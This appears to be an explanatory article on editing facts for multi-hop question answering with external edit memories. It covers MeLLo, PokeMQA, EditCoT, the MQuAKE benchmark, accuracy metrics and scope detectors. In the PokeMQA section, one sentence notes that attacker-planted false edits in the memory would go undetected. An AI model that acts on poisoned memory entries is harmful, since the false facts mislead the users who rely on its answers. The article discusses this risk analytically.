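# Answering multi-step questions from an edit memory: MeLLo, PokeMQA, DeepEdit and related systems

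## Answering multi-step questions after facts change

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answers about particular facts without retraining it. This is useful because a model learns facts from text collected before some date, and those facts can become outdated when, for example, a head of government loses office or a footballer changes clubs. Getting a model to repeat a new fact is easier than getting it to correctly answer questions that depend on that fact without mentioning it. For example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" changes when a new Prime Minister takes office, even if no one's marriage has changed.

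MeLLo, PokeMQA and DeepEdit are systems for answering multi-step questions after facts change. They leave the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and keep the changed facts in a separate list. They split a question into smaller questions about one fact each, and check the list as they work out the answer.

### Triples, edits and hops

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, introduced both MeLLo and the benchmark that most later work uses. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object:

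$$e = (s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$$

A question that needs several facts corresponds to a chain of triples in which each object is the subject of the next:

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1),\quad (o_1, r_2, o_2),\quad \dots,\quad (o_{n-1}, r_n, o_n)$$

Each triple in the chain is one hop. The question names only the first subject, $s_1$, and describes the relations. The answer is the last object, $o_n$, and the answerer has to work out the entities in between.

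The Prime Minister question has two hops. Before the edit, the chain runs from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson to his spouse, Carrie Johnson. After the edit (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak), it runs from the United Kingdom to Sunak to his spouse, Akshata Murty. A correct answer combines the new fact from the edit with an old fact about Sunak's marriage, which has to come from the model's own weights because the edit doesn't include it.

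The example keeps needing new edits. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer (Hindustan Times, *Andy Burnham family*), and the answer changed from Victoria Starmer to Marie-France van Heel. *Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Cleary and Sutherland, 2026) reports that the couple married in October 2000. A model trained well before the handover could therefore already contain the fact that they are married, and one stored edit recording Burnham as prime minister would be enough to correct the answer.

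### Two places to put an edit

In *PokeMQA*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) divide editing methods into those that write the new fact into the model's weights and those that store it in an external memory.

Edit-memory systems are repeatedly compared with three methods that change a model's weights. ROME (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*) treats one middle feed-forward layer as a lookup table, with the subject as key and the object as value. It adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's weights so that the key retrieves the new object. MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) spreads the change over a range of layers, six in GPT-J, and can insert thousands of facts at once. MEND (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*) trains small auxiliary networks that turn the ordinary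 fine-tuning gradient for one corrected answer into a more targeted weight update.

Models edited with ROME or MEMIT usually state the new fact but mostly fail on questions that build on it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) presents a fix for ROME that only partly solves this problem.

An edit memory leaves the base model $f$ unchanged. Zhong and colleagues describe editing as a function that takes $f$ and a set of edits $\mathcal{E}$ and returns an edited model $f^*$. For a memory system, $f^*$ consists of the original model, the stored edits, and the procedure that connects them. Users can therefore edit a model that is available only through an API, and can withdraw an edit by deleting it from the memory.

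### The WALL-E case

One case in MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, pairs two invented edits with the three-hop question "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits | Edited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton) | (WALL-E, creator, James Watt) | Yes |
| 2 | (Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar) | (James Watt, employer, University of Glasgow) | No |
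| 3 | (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville) | (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Beijing) | Yes |

The correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. The middle hop is awkward because its triple differs between the two columns even though nobody edited it. The base model has to supply the fact that James Watt was employed at Glasgow, which became relevant only because of the first edit.

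A wrong answer in this case helps show which edit the system missed. A system that overlooks the edit to WALL-E's creator answers Emeryville and never reaches the edit about the University of Glasgow. A system that applies the first edit but overlooks the second answers Glasgow. The question doesn't mention the University of Glasgow, so searching the memory with the full question might find the edit about WALL-E but gives little reason to select the one about the university. That edit becomes easy to find only after the first two hops have answers, which is the main argument for working through the question step by step.

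### How the benchmark came about

Zhong and colleagues built the cases from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They chose 37 common relations (spouse, employer, capital and so on), kept the most heavily linked entities, and sampled chains of two, three or four facts. They used rules to remove chains that would make silly questions, such as those that loop back on themselves or repeat a relation. They then told ChatGPT to write three phrasings of each question without naming the entities in the middle of the chain. The questions are grammatical but stiff, and the authors list the lack of human-written ones as a limitation.

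They also dropped any chain containing an unedited fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. So if GPT-J gets the WALL-E question wrong, it should not be because it never learned where James Watt worked. The filter doesn't ensure this for other models. Before any editing, Vicuna-7B could recall every fact in the chain for only 62.4% of cases.

One of the benchmark's two parts, MQuAKE-CF (for "counterfactual"), uses invented edits. Each edit replaces the object in one hop of a chain with another object that occurs with the same relation, so a creator is replaced by another creator and a city by another city. The dataset includes only cases where the edits change the final answer, which gives 9,218 cases with one to four edits each. Invented edits are useful for testing because a model can't have read them during training.

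MQuAKE-T (for "temporal") uses real changes, found by comparing the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. Most differences were reclassifications rather than events, so the dataset uses six relations selected by hand. Each of its 1,868 cases has one edit, and most are short: 1,421 have two hops, 445 have three, and 2 have four. Results on MQuAKE-T are therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles long chains.

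Most experiments on the counterfactual part of MQuAKE use a subset of 3,000 cases, which has two versions. The original, which Gu and colleagues used, has 1,000 cases for each chain length. Zhong and colleagues replaced it in September 2024 because edits from different cases contradicted one another. The new version has 1,135 two-hop, 1,136 three-hop and 729 four-hop cases. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. The benchmark also had other errors, but researchers still use it. *EngramEdit* (2026) applies the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, and *TASK Memory* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare text notes with weight changes.

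### Edit batches

An edit batch is the set of test cases whose edits are active at the same time. Zhong and colleagues ran the counterfactual subset in batches of 1, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 cases. With a batch of one, the memory for the WALL-E question holds only the two relevant edits. With all 3,000 cases active, it holds thousands, of which the same two are relevant. Gu and colleagues counted 2,786 distinct edits in their version of the subset.

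Batch size is measured in cases rather than edited facts, so a large batch can contain few edits. The 1,868 cases of MQuAKE-T contain only 96 distinct edits, because many questions depend on the same change of office. The full set therefore probably gives a retriever fewer edits to search than 100 counterfactual cases, which average about two edits each. Good performance on the full temporal set does not show that a system can handle a large memory.

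### Two ways to count a correct answer

Multi-hop accuracy looks only at the final answer. Each case $i$ has a set $Q_i$ of three phrasings and a correct post-edit answer $a_i^*$, and the case counts if the system gets any of the three right:

$$\text{Multi-hop accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q \in Q_i} f^*(q) = a_i^*\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bigvee$ means "or". Under this rule, a system with a 40% chance of answering each phrasing correctly would score 78% if its three attempts were independent. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the real inflation is smaller, but multi-hop accuracy still overstates how often a user who asks once gets the right answer.

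A final answer can also be right by luck. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the continent where Lionel Messi's football club is located. There are few continents, and a system that picks the wrong club may well land on the right one. They therefore proposed hop-wise accuracy (Hop-Acc), which compares the whole sequence of intermediate answers with the correct one. Write $\mathcal{P}(q)$ for the path of entities that the system produces and $\mathcal{P}_i^*$ for the correct path after the edits, which in the WALL-E case is ⟨WALL-E, James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing⟩. Then:

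$$\text{Hop-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q \in Q_i} \mathcal{P}(q) = \mathcal{P}_i^*\Big]$$

The same any-of-three rule applies to hop-wise accuracy. The last entry in the path is the final answer, so hop-wise accuracy can't exceed multi-hop accuracy on the same run. The gap between them is the share of cases that a system got right only through a faulty path. The metric requires a separate answer at each step, so it doesn't apply to methods that write their reasoning as free text.

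Zhong and colleagues use two further measures, mainly for weight editors. Edit-wise success is the share of edits that the model states correctly when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets every fact in the chain right when asked about each one separately. A model can do well on both measures and still answer the multi-hop question incorrectly.

### Where the approach came from

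Edit memories predate MeLLo. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which adds three parts to an unchanged base model: a store of edits, a classifier that estimates whether an input falls within the scope of each edit, and a small second model. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, the second model answers using the corresponding edit; otherwise the base model answers. In one of the paper's examples, the edit is "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", and its scope includes rephrasings as well as questions such as where Johnson is prime minister.

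SERAC retrieves at most one edit per input, but the WALL-E question needs two, so even a perfect classifier would not be enough. Splitting the question removes this limit because each hop gets its own search.

The method of splitting a question into subquestions came from work on prompting that did not involve editing. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to break a problem into easier subproblems and solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. The method did especially well on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands like "run left and walk" into sequences of actions. On commands longer than the training examples, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with this method and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning without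 first dividing the problem.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, 2023) introduces self-ask, which is even closer to MeLLo. The model writes follow-up questions and answers them before answering the original one. Because these questions have a fixed format, a search engine can supply the answers. MeLLo is roughly self-ask with a list of edits in place of the search engine and an added check on whether the retrieved edit is relevant.

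### What a builder has to get right

A working system has to handle six jobs, and a mistake in one can spoil the others.

1. Store the edits. MeLLo and PokeMQA use templates to turn each triple into a sentence, such as "WALL-E was created by James Watt". The memory should hold only one object for a given subject and relation, so an edit naming Burnham has to replace the one naming Starmer, not sit beside it.
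2. Split the question. The first subquestion for WALL-E asks who created it. The next has to name James Watt, which means that a step-by-step system can't write it in advance.
3. Find the relevant edit. Most systems split first and search afterwards, as *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) points out, and a perfectly sensible subquestion may fail to match the stored fact.
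4. Decide whether the edit applies. A search for the nearest match returns something even when the memory has nothing useful. For James Watt's employer it might return an edit about somebody else's employer, which the system has to reject in favour of the model's own knowledge. *Reason-KE++* (2025) lists irrelevant edits among the two basic difficulties of the task.
5. Carry the answer forward. If the first hop yields James Watt but the next subquestion asks about Andrew Stanton, finding the edit was wasted effort.
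6. Score the result. Hop-wise accuracy needs every intermediate answer in a form that a program can read, so the output format has to provide for scoring from the start.

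## Running the basic loop with MeLLo

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues published with MQuAKE, is about as simple as a complete edit-memory system can be. It consists of a list of sentences, an off-the-shelf search model and one prompt. Many later systems keep this design and replace one of the parts.

### Building the memory

MeLLo's templates turn each edit into a sentence that states only the new fact. For example, the edit (John Farrell, employer, Boston Red Sox → FC Groningen) becomes "John Farrell is employed by FC Groningen". Once someone has written a template for each relation, new edits can be added without human work.

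Contriever, a pretrained retrieval model, then turns every sentence into a vector. To search the memory, the program turns a subquestion $q$ into a vector in the same way and takes the closest stored sentence:

$$\hat{e}(q) = \arg\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(q),\, \phi(t(e))\big)$$

Here $t(e)$ is the sentence made from edit $e$, $\phi$ is Contriever's vector for a text, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two vectors are. The formula has no threshold for rejecting a poor match. The search also returns only one sentence, so the model doesn't receive the right edit if it ranks second.

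The search compares a question with a statement, which is not ideal because the two can be worded quite differently. The later design in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* stores each edit with a one-hop question that the edit answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) present another system, EditCoT, in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*. On MQuAKE, it instead compares each step of the model's written reasoning with the old facts, then looks up the fact that replaced the closest match.

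### The loop

The prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by the new question. The model writes a subquestion and a tentative answer from its own weights. The program then stops the model, searches the memory with the subquestion, pastes in the retrieved sentence and lets the model continue. The model writes whether the sentence contradicts the tentative answer and gives the resulting intermediate answer. Then it either writes another subquestion or finishes.

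```
# Setup
sentences = [fill_template(edit) for edit in edits]
index     = contriever_vectors(sentences)

# Answering one question
text = worked_examples + question
repeat at most max_rounds times:
    subquestion, tentative = model continues text
    fact = sentence in index closest to subquestion
    if model judges that fact contradicts tentative:
        answer = object given in fact
    else:
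        answer = tentative
    add subquestion, tentative, fact and answer to text
    if model writes a final answer:
        return it
return no answer
```

MeLLo keeps everything in one growing text, so the model can use the answer from one hop in the next. For example, it can write "Jared Kushner" into its second subquestion because the name appears a few lines above.

The loop needs a limit, because a model that never writes a final answer would otherwise go on forever. Wang and colleagues give MeLLo's official setting as four retrieval rounds. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) allowed it five hops, to keep the running time of the experiments reasonable. A four-hop question needs all four rounds, so a single repeated or unnecessary subquestion is enough to make MeLLo fail. Stopping early doesn't produce even a rough answer, because MeLLo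 reaches its final answer only at the last hop. As expected, when Wang and colleagues varied the limit, MeLLo's accuracy was low in the first rounds.

### The Kushner example

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the loop with a three-hop question that asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The edit makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada, so the correct answer changes from Washington to Ottawa. MeLLo's prompt includes the same example as a demonstration for the model.

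| Hop | Subquestion | Tentative answer | Retrieved edit | Contradiction? | Answer carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Courtney Love | No | Jared Kushner |
| 2 | What is the country of citizenship of Jared Kushner? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Yes | Canada |
| 3 | What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of United States is Seattle | No | Ottawa |

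Only the second hop uses an edit. At the first, no edit concerns Ivanka Trump's marriage, but the search always returns something, so it retrieves an edit about David Cameron's marriage, which the model must treat as irrelevant. The edit retrieved at the third hop is harder to dismiss, because the subquestion is about a capital city and the edit gives the capital of the country that was the tentative answer one hop earlier. The model should still ignore it, because the edit at the second hop changed that answer to Canada.

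The Seattle edit also shows how a mistake spreads. Suppose the model had overlooked the Kushner edit and kept "United States" at the second hop. Its next subquestion would have been about the capital of the United States, and the search would presumably have returned the same sentence about Seattle. This time the sentence would have contradicted the tentative answer, Washington, so the loop would have ended with Seattle, which is wrong both before and after the edits, even though the third hop had worked as designed.

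The second hop is also slightly odd, because a person can hold two citizenships, so "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada" doesn't strictly contradict the claim that he is a citizen of the United States. The example treats it as a contradiction because an edit replaces the old object, a convention the model has to pick up from the worked examples. A model that reads the two sentences literally could reasonably keep the outdated answer. The same problem occurs with edits to a person's employer, since people can have more than one.

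### One prompt, three jobs

Contriever searches for edits, and the base model writes the subquestions, answers them, and judges whether each retrieved edit contradicts the answer. A single prompt covers the model's three jobs, which makes the system easy to build. It needs no training, because Contriever comes pretrained and the base model only has to follow a pattern. The program exchanges only text with the model, so closed models work too. Zhong and colleagues ran it on models of up to 175 billion parameters.

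The drawback is that the model can fail at any of the three jobs, and no other part of the system would detect the error.

**Writing the subquestion.** If the model writes a subquestion about the wrong thing, the search may miss the relevant edit. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in EditCoT, which searches with reasoning steps instead of subquestions. The question was which country the sport played by NK Nafta Lendava, a Slovenian football club, came from. A stored edit had changed football's origin from England to Hong Kong. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote about where the club is located. The search found nothing, and the reasoning still ended at Slovenia. MeLLo would fail in the same way if its subquestion were about the club's location.

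**Answering from the weights.** The model's tentative answer needs to be correct only at unedited hops, where it is the only source of the fact, because an edit will replace it at the others. An edit can also send the chain to an entity that the model has little information about, and MeLLo can't look up ordinary facts that aren't in the edit memory.

The model can retrieve a relevant edit and still fail to use it. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, on a science question, Llama-3-8B under MeLLo retrieved a relevant edit but didn't notice that it conflicted with the tentative answer. In another, the model retrieved an edit that made Maurice Maeterlinck the author of Harry Potter and recognised the conflict, but didn't apply the edit. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models resist outside information that contradicts what they know. That may be true, but an ordinary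 failure to follow instructions would look the same in a case study.

The opposite mistake is to accept an edit that is irrelevant to the subquestion. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this using questions from DUNE, a benchmark whose edits are free-form text, that none of the stored edits should affect. Llama-3-8B got 65.2% right before any editing and 58.0% with MeLLo. A plain retrieval system, which puts the retrieved text in front of the model without checking for conflicts, got 34.3%. MeLLo's check therefore seems to help a great deal, though accuracy still fell about seven points below that of the unedited model.

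All three jobs also depend on the model keeping to the format, because the program has to find the subquestion in the text before it can search. This is a serious weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested MeLLo on the counterfactual subset of MQuAKE, it scored only 10.0% with Llama-3-8B and 5.8% with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model from Alibaba. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored 15.0% on a sample of 300 cases. They noticed that GPT-4o had trouble keeping to the prompt format and added an instruction to follow the examples.

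The clearest sign of trouble comes from LeKUBE, a benchmark about changes in Chinese law, for which Wang and colleagues translated the MeLLo prompt. MeLLo with Qwen2.5-14B scored 18.6% on the true/false questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the system often failed to produce a usable answer. The same model scored 69.2% with plain retrieval, so the questions weren't too hard for it.

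Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on correct reasoning for other multi-hop questions helped only a little, with Wang and colleagues reporting that MeLLo's score rose from 10.0% to 12.6%. Training a model for one specific job looks more promising. EditCoT uses a separately trained model to rewrite the reasoning after each edit. When Wang and colleagues gave that job to the base model without this training, accuracy on 300 cases fell from 40.3% to 29.7% with Llama and to 26.7% with Qwen. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones would probably follow the format better, but a prompt written for one model may still not work on another.

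### Small errors multiply

A multi-hop answer normally needs every hop to be right. Let $p_i$ be the chance that hop $i$ comes out right, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance of getting the whole chain right is then

$$P(\text{all hops right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If every hop has the same chance $p$ of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ hops right is $p^n$. A system that gets 90% of hops right would complete about 66% of four-hop chains, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

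| Success per hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

To get four-hop questions right 90% of the time, the system would need about 97.4% per hop.

Each hop is itself a product of smaller steps, and the steps that matter depend on whether the fact has an edit:

$$p_{\text{edited}} = s \cdot r \cdot c \qquad\qquad p_{\text{unedited}} = s \cdot a \cdot k$$

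In both cases the model has to write a suitable subquestion ($s$). At an edited hop, the search must then return the right edit ($r$), and the model must recognise the conflict and apply the edit ($c$). At an unedited hop, the tentative answer must be right ($a$), and the model must keep it despite whatever the search returned ($k$). The WALL-E question from earlier has two edited hops with an unedited one between them, so it takes nine successful steps. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the system would complete all nine only 63% of the time.

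Real scores should be somewhat better than this arithmetic predicts. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that stops following the format may get every step of one question wrong and then do fine on the next. The final answer can also be right by luck, and MQuAKE's any-of-three rule raises the score further. The arithmetic still explains why a loop that looks reliable on single facts can do badly on chains.

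### What happens as the memory grows

Zhong and colleagues checked how often MeLLo, running with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, retrieved every edit a case needed, and compared this with how often it answered the case correctly. The last column below is the accuracy divided by the retrieval rate.

| Cases active at once | All needed edits retrieved | Answered correctly | Accuracy ÷ retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
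| 1 | 88.1% | 52.1% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 68.5% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 31.8% | 51.3% |
| 3,000 | 59.7% | 30.9% | 51.8% |

With only one case active, most of the missing 11.9% in retrieval must come from cases with several edits, because a case with a single edit puts only one sentence in memory and every search returns it. When there are several edits, the search can pick the wrong one, or an early mistake can lead the model away from the subquestion that would have found the next edit.

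Zhong and colleagues also write that MeLLo answers 73.1% of cases correctly when it has retrieved all the relevant edits, but this doesn't fit their table. With one case active, MeLLo retrieves all the relevant edits in 88.1% of cases, so its overall accuracy would be at least 64% (73.1% of 88.1%), well above the reported 52.1%. The last column gives an upper limit on accuracy among cases with complete retrieval, reached only if every correct answer came from such a case, and its highest value is 59.1%. The 73.1% figure is still in the paper's September 2024 revision. It is probably left over from an earlier version, before the authors replaced the contradictory cases and updated the results, so the table is the better source to cite.

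Retrieval falls by 19.6 points as the number of active cases grows from one to 100, and by another 8.8 points from 100 to 3,000. In relative terms, the first increase reduces retrieval by 22% and accuracy by 32%, so something besides retrieval must also be getting worse. The second reduces both by about an eighth, so worse retrieval could account for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

The contradiction check is the most likely cause. When one case is active, an irrelevant result can only be another edit to the same chain. With 100 active, it is the closest match among a couple of hundred edits and may look much like an answer. Wang and colleagues found an example in EditCoT, which uses the same retriever. Asked which sport goes with John Farrell's employer, the system correctly moved Farrell to FC Groningen and arrived at association football. It then retrieved an edit linking another Dutch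 club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, to baseball. The system treated this as a conflict, moved Farrell to Apeldoorn and answered baseball. This combination of an irrelevant retrieval and a false conflict was rare in EditCoT, occurring in one or two of the 200 cases that Wang and colleagues read by hand. MeLLo's rate could well be higher, because it has no trained editor and checks for conflicts in the middle of a longer prompt.

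The table also shows that a better search could fix only some of MeLLo's errors. With 3,000 cases active, MeLLo missed at least one edit in 40.3% of cases. In at least another 28.8%, it retrieved every edit it needed and still answered wrong. With one case active, it did this in at least 36.0% of cases, about three times the share in which it missed an edit.

*MQA-KEAL* (2024), which describes a related system for Arabic, reports a similar spread of faults. In a random sample of 50 errors, it attributes about 25% to retrieval, 17% to badly split questions, 11% to wrong answers from the base model and almost half to "miscellaneous" causes. The sample is too small to rank the causes with any confidence, but no single fix would have removed most of the errors.

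If every hop had the same chance of success, GPT-3.5's score of 52.1% on the subset's mix of two-, three- and four-hop cases would imply a success rate of roughly 79% per hop, and its score of 30.9% would imply roughly 65%. Both estimates overstate how reliable each hop was, because the scores allow three attempts per case. At 65% per hop, the system would answer about 18% of four-hop questions correctly.

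## Deciding whether an edit applies with PokeMQA

Gu and colleagues trace many of MeLLo's errors to its single prompt, which uses a few worked examples to teach the model both to split a question and to recognise a contradiction. They argue that the examples give the model too little practice to learn to judge contradictions properly, and that the material about edits distracts it from the structure of the question it has to split. Their system, PokeMQA, leaves the splitting to the base model and uses a scope detector, a small classifier trained for the purpose, to decide whether an edit applies.

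### From contradiction to scope

PokeMQA's detector checks whether an edit answers the subquestion, so it doesn't need a tentative answer, whereas MeLLo's model checks the edit against its own tentative answer. PokeMQA's check also avoids the dual-citizenship problem in the Kushner example, because "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada" plainly answers a question about Kushner's citizenship.

Gu and colleagues define the scope of an edit $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ as the set of single-hop questions that ask for relation $r$ of subject $s$, whatever their wording. "What is the country of origin of hockey?" and "Where did hockey originate?" are both in the scope of an edit about hockey's origin. Unlike SERAC's scope, this one excludes reversed questions such as "Where is Boris Johnson prime minister?" The narrower scope is simpler for the detector to learn, but it depends on the base model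 generating questions that go from subject to object, as the stored edits do.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who is the head of state of the country where Messi holds citizenship, and an edit has changed his citizenship to the United States. The base model writes the subquestion "What is the country of citizenship of Messi?" The detector finds the edit, and the program inserts "Messi is a citizen of United States" on the line where the model would otherwise have written its own answer. The model extracts "United States" and writes a second subquestion about that country's head of state. No edit covers this subquestion, so the model answers from its weights with Joe Biden, who was president when the paper came out.

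Because the edit appears as an answer already given, the base model has little opportunity to override it. This should prevent the MeLLo failures in which a model retrieved the right edit but did not use it. But when the detector picks the wrong edit, no later step catches the mistake. False edits planted by an attacker would also go uncaught, a danger that Gu and colleagues list among the limitations of memory-based editing.

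### Filtering first, then reading closely

Mitchell and colleagues had already tried two designs for SERAC's scope classifier. One turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and measures the distance between them. The other reads the two texts together, which allows finer comparisons but requires a separate run for every edit in memory. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the second design very slow and adds that SERAC will probably answer wrongly whenever it ranks the wrong edit first.

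PokeMQA uses both designs in sequence. Each is a fine-tuned copy of DistilBERT, a small language model that is cheap to run. The pre-detector, $g_\phi$, makes one vector $v(t)$ from the edit sentence $t$ and another, $v(q)$, from the subquestion $q$. It treats the negative squared distance between them as a log-likelihood, which gives the score

$$g_\phi(t, q) = \exp\big(-\lVert v(t) - v(q) \rVert^2\big)$$

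Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. An edit passes if it scores at least 0.5, which happens when the squared distance between the vectors is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The program can compute the vectors for all the edits in advance, so a new subquestion needs only one run of DistilBERT and some quick arithmetic.

The conflict disambiguator, $g_\psi$, then joins each remaining edit to the subquestion and reads the pair as one text. It also produces a score between 0 and 1. The whole procedure is short:

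```
candidates = edits with pre-detector score >= 0.5
if candidates is empty:
    return no edit
if candidates contains exactly one edit:
    return that edit
accepted = candidates with disambiguator score >= 0.5
if accepted is empty:
    return no edit
return the edit in accepted with the highest disambiguator score
```

The filter greatly reduces the number of predictions the disambiguator has to make. With all 3,000 counterfactual cases active, the memory holds 2,786 distinct edits, but Gu and colleagues report an average of only 2.75 disambiguator predictions when Llama-2-7B is the base model. They don't specify whether that is per subquestion or per question, but it is small either way. The average is higher on MQuAKE-T, at 4.57, even though that memory contains just 96 edits, probably because the temporal edits all come from six relations and so look much alike. The number of similar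 edits seems to affect the average more than the total size of the memory does.

Oddly, if only one edit passes the pre-detector, PokeMQA accepts it without running the disambiguator. For example, the unedited hop in the WALL-E question asks who employed James Watt. If the irrelevant edit "John Farrell is employed by FC Groningen" were the only one to pass the pre-detector, PokeMQA would accept it and continue the chain from a Dutch football club. If two irrelevant edits had passed, the disambiguator would have examined both and might have rejected them.

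Checking a lone candidate with the disambiguator would require one more run of a small model and would sometimes reject a correct edit that PokeMQA now accepts. Gu and colleagues don't compare this check with accepting the candidate unchecked, so a builder would have to test both.

### Training the detector

Gu and colleagues built the training data from the edits in MQuAKE-CF, the full counterfactual dataset, after removing any that shared both subject and relation with a fact in their test sets. They used templates to turn the remaining edits into sentences and had Vicuna-13B, an open model, write three differently worded questions for each. For "basketball was created in the country of Spain", the examples in the prompt include "Where is basketball originated from?" and "What is the name of the country of origin of basketball?"

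These pairs show the detector only what a match looks like. To teach it what a mismatch looks like, the training procedure pairs each edit $t_i$ with questions $q_n$ that belong to other edits, a technique called negative sampling. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log g(t_i, q_i) - \mathbb{E}_{q_n \sim P_n}\big[\log(1 - g(t_i, q_n))\big]$$

where $q_i$ is the edit's own question and $P_n$ picks uniformly from the other questions in the same training batch. Suppose the detector gives the matching question 0.9. If it gives a mismatched question 0.2, the loss is about 0.33. If it gives the mismatched question 0.8, the loss rises to about 1.71, and training pushes that score down.

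Gu and colleagues trained the two parts separately. They used batches of 1,024 pairs and 20 negative samples for the pre-detector, and batches of 256 pairs and one negative sample for the disambiguator. Random negatives suit the pre-detector, which discards obviously irrelevant edits. They suit the disambiguator less well, because in use it receives only edits that already look plausible. If MQuAKE's 37 relations were equally common, only about one random negative in 37 would concern the same relation as the edit.

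Mitchell and colleagues deliberately included harder examples in one of SERAC's tests. For instance, they paired an edit about what type of submarine the USS Lawrence was with a mismatched question about what type the USS Sumner was. Training PokeMQA's disambiguator on examples like this is an obvious improvement to try.

### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

Gu and colleagues found that using ordinary classification accuracy to decide when to stop training and which version of the detector to keep often left the detector undertrained. They attribute this to the special nature of the task without elaborating. A likely cause is that nearly every pairing of an edit with a question is a mismatch, so a detector that rejected everything would be right almost every time.

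Even a very accurate detector can make errors on most subquestions when the memory is large. Suppose it accepts one in every thousand irrelevant edits. If its errors were independent and the memory held 2,786 edits, one of them relevant, it would accept at least one irrelevant edit for about 94% of subquestions, since $1 - 0.999^{2785} \approx 0.94$.

Gu and colleagues therefore use two measures that look at all the edits competing for a question. Success Rate is the share of questions for which the right edit scores at least as high as every other edit in the validation set:

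$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, g(t_i, q_i) \ge g(t, q_i) \text{ for every } t \,\big]$$

Block Rate is the share of questions for which every wrong edit scores below 0.5:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, g(t, q_i) < 0.5 \text{ for every } t \ne t_i \,\big]$$

They keep the version with the highest sum of the two measures. This is clearly better than selecting by accuracy, but neither measure requires the right edit to reach the 0.5 threshold. A detector that always gave the right edit 0.3 and every other edit 0.1 would score 100% on both and never retrieve anything. The training loss pushes correct pairs towards 1, so this extreme is unlikely, but a builder should still record how often the right edit passes the threshold, which takes one more line of code.

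### A hint for the first subquestion

PokeMQA's other addition helps the base model write the first subquestion, which requires finding the starting entity inside a long nested question. Later subquestions are fairly easy to write because the previous answer supplies the subject.

Before the model begins, an entity-linking program called ELQ finds the named entity in the question and matches it to an entry in Wikidata. PokeMQA then takes one fact about what kind of thing the entity is, choosing at random between Wikidata's "instance of" and "subclass of" relations. A template adds this fact to the question as a line such as "Entity of Question: Messi, a human". Gu and colleagues call this the knowledge prompt.

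The hint contains almost no knowledge, but it makes a considerable difference. The table shows the share of counterfactual cases in which PokeMQA with GPT-3.5 answered the first subquestion correctly.

| Active cases | Hint? | 2-hop questions | 3-hop questions | 4-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 74.0% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| One | Yes | 83.8% | 64.4% | 55.1% |
| All 3,000 | No | 71.2% | 50.4% | 36.8% |
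| All 3,000 | Yes | 80.4% | 61.0% | 44.7% |

The first subquestion always asks for a single fact, but the model does much worse when that fact is part of a longer question. Gu and colleagues think the hint helps because the model no longer has to identify the entity while splitting the question. The results fit that explanation, but they didn't test whether naming the entity would help as much without adding that Messi is a human.

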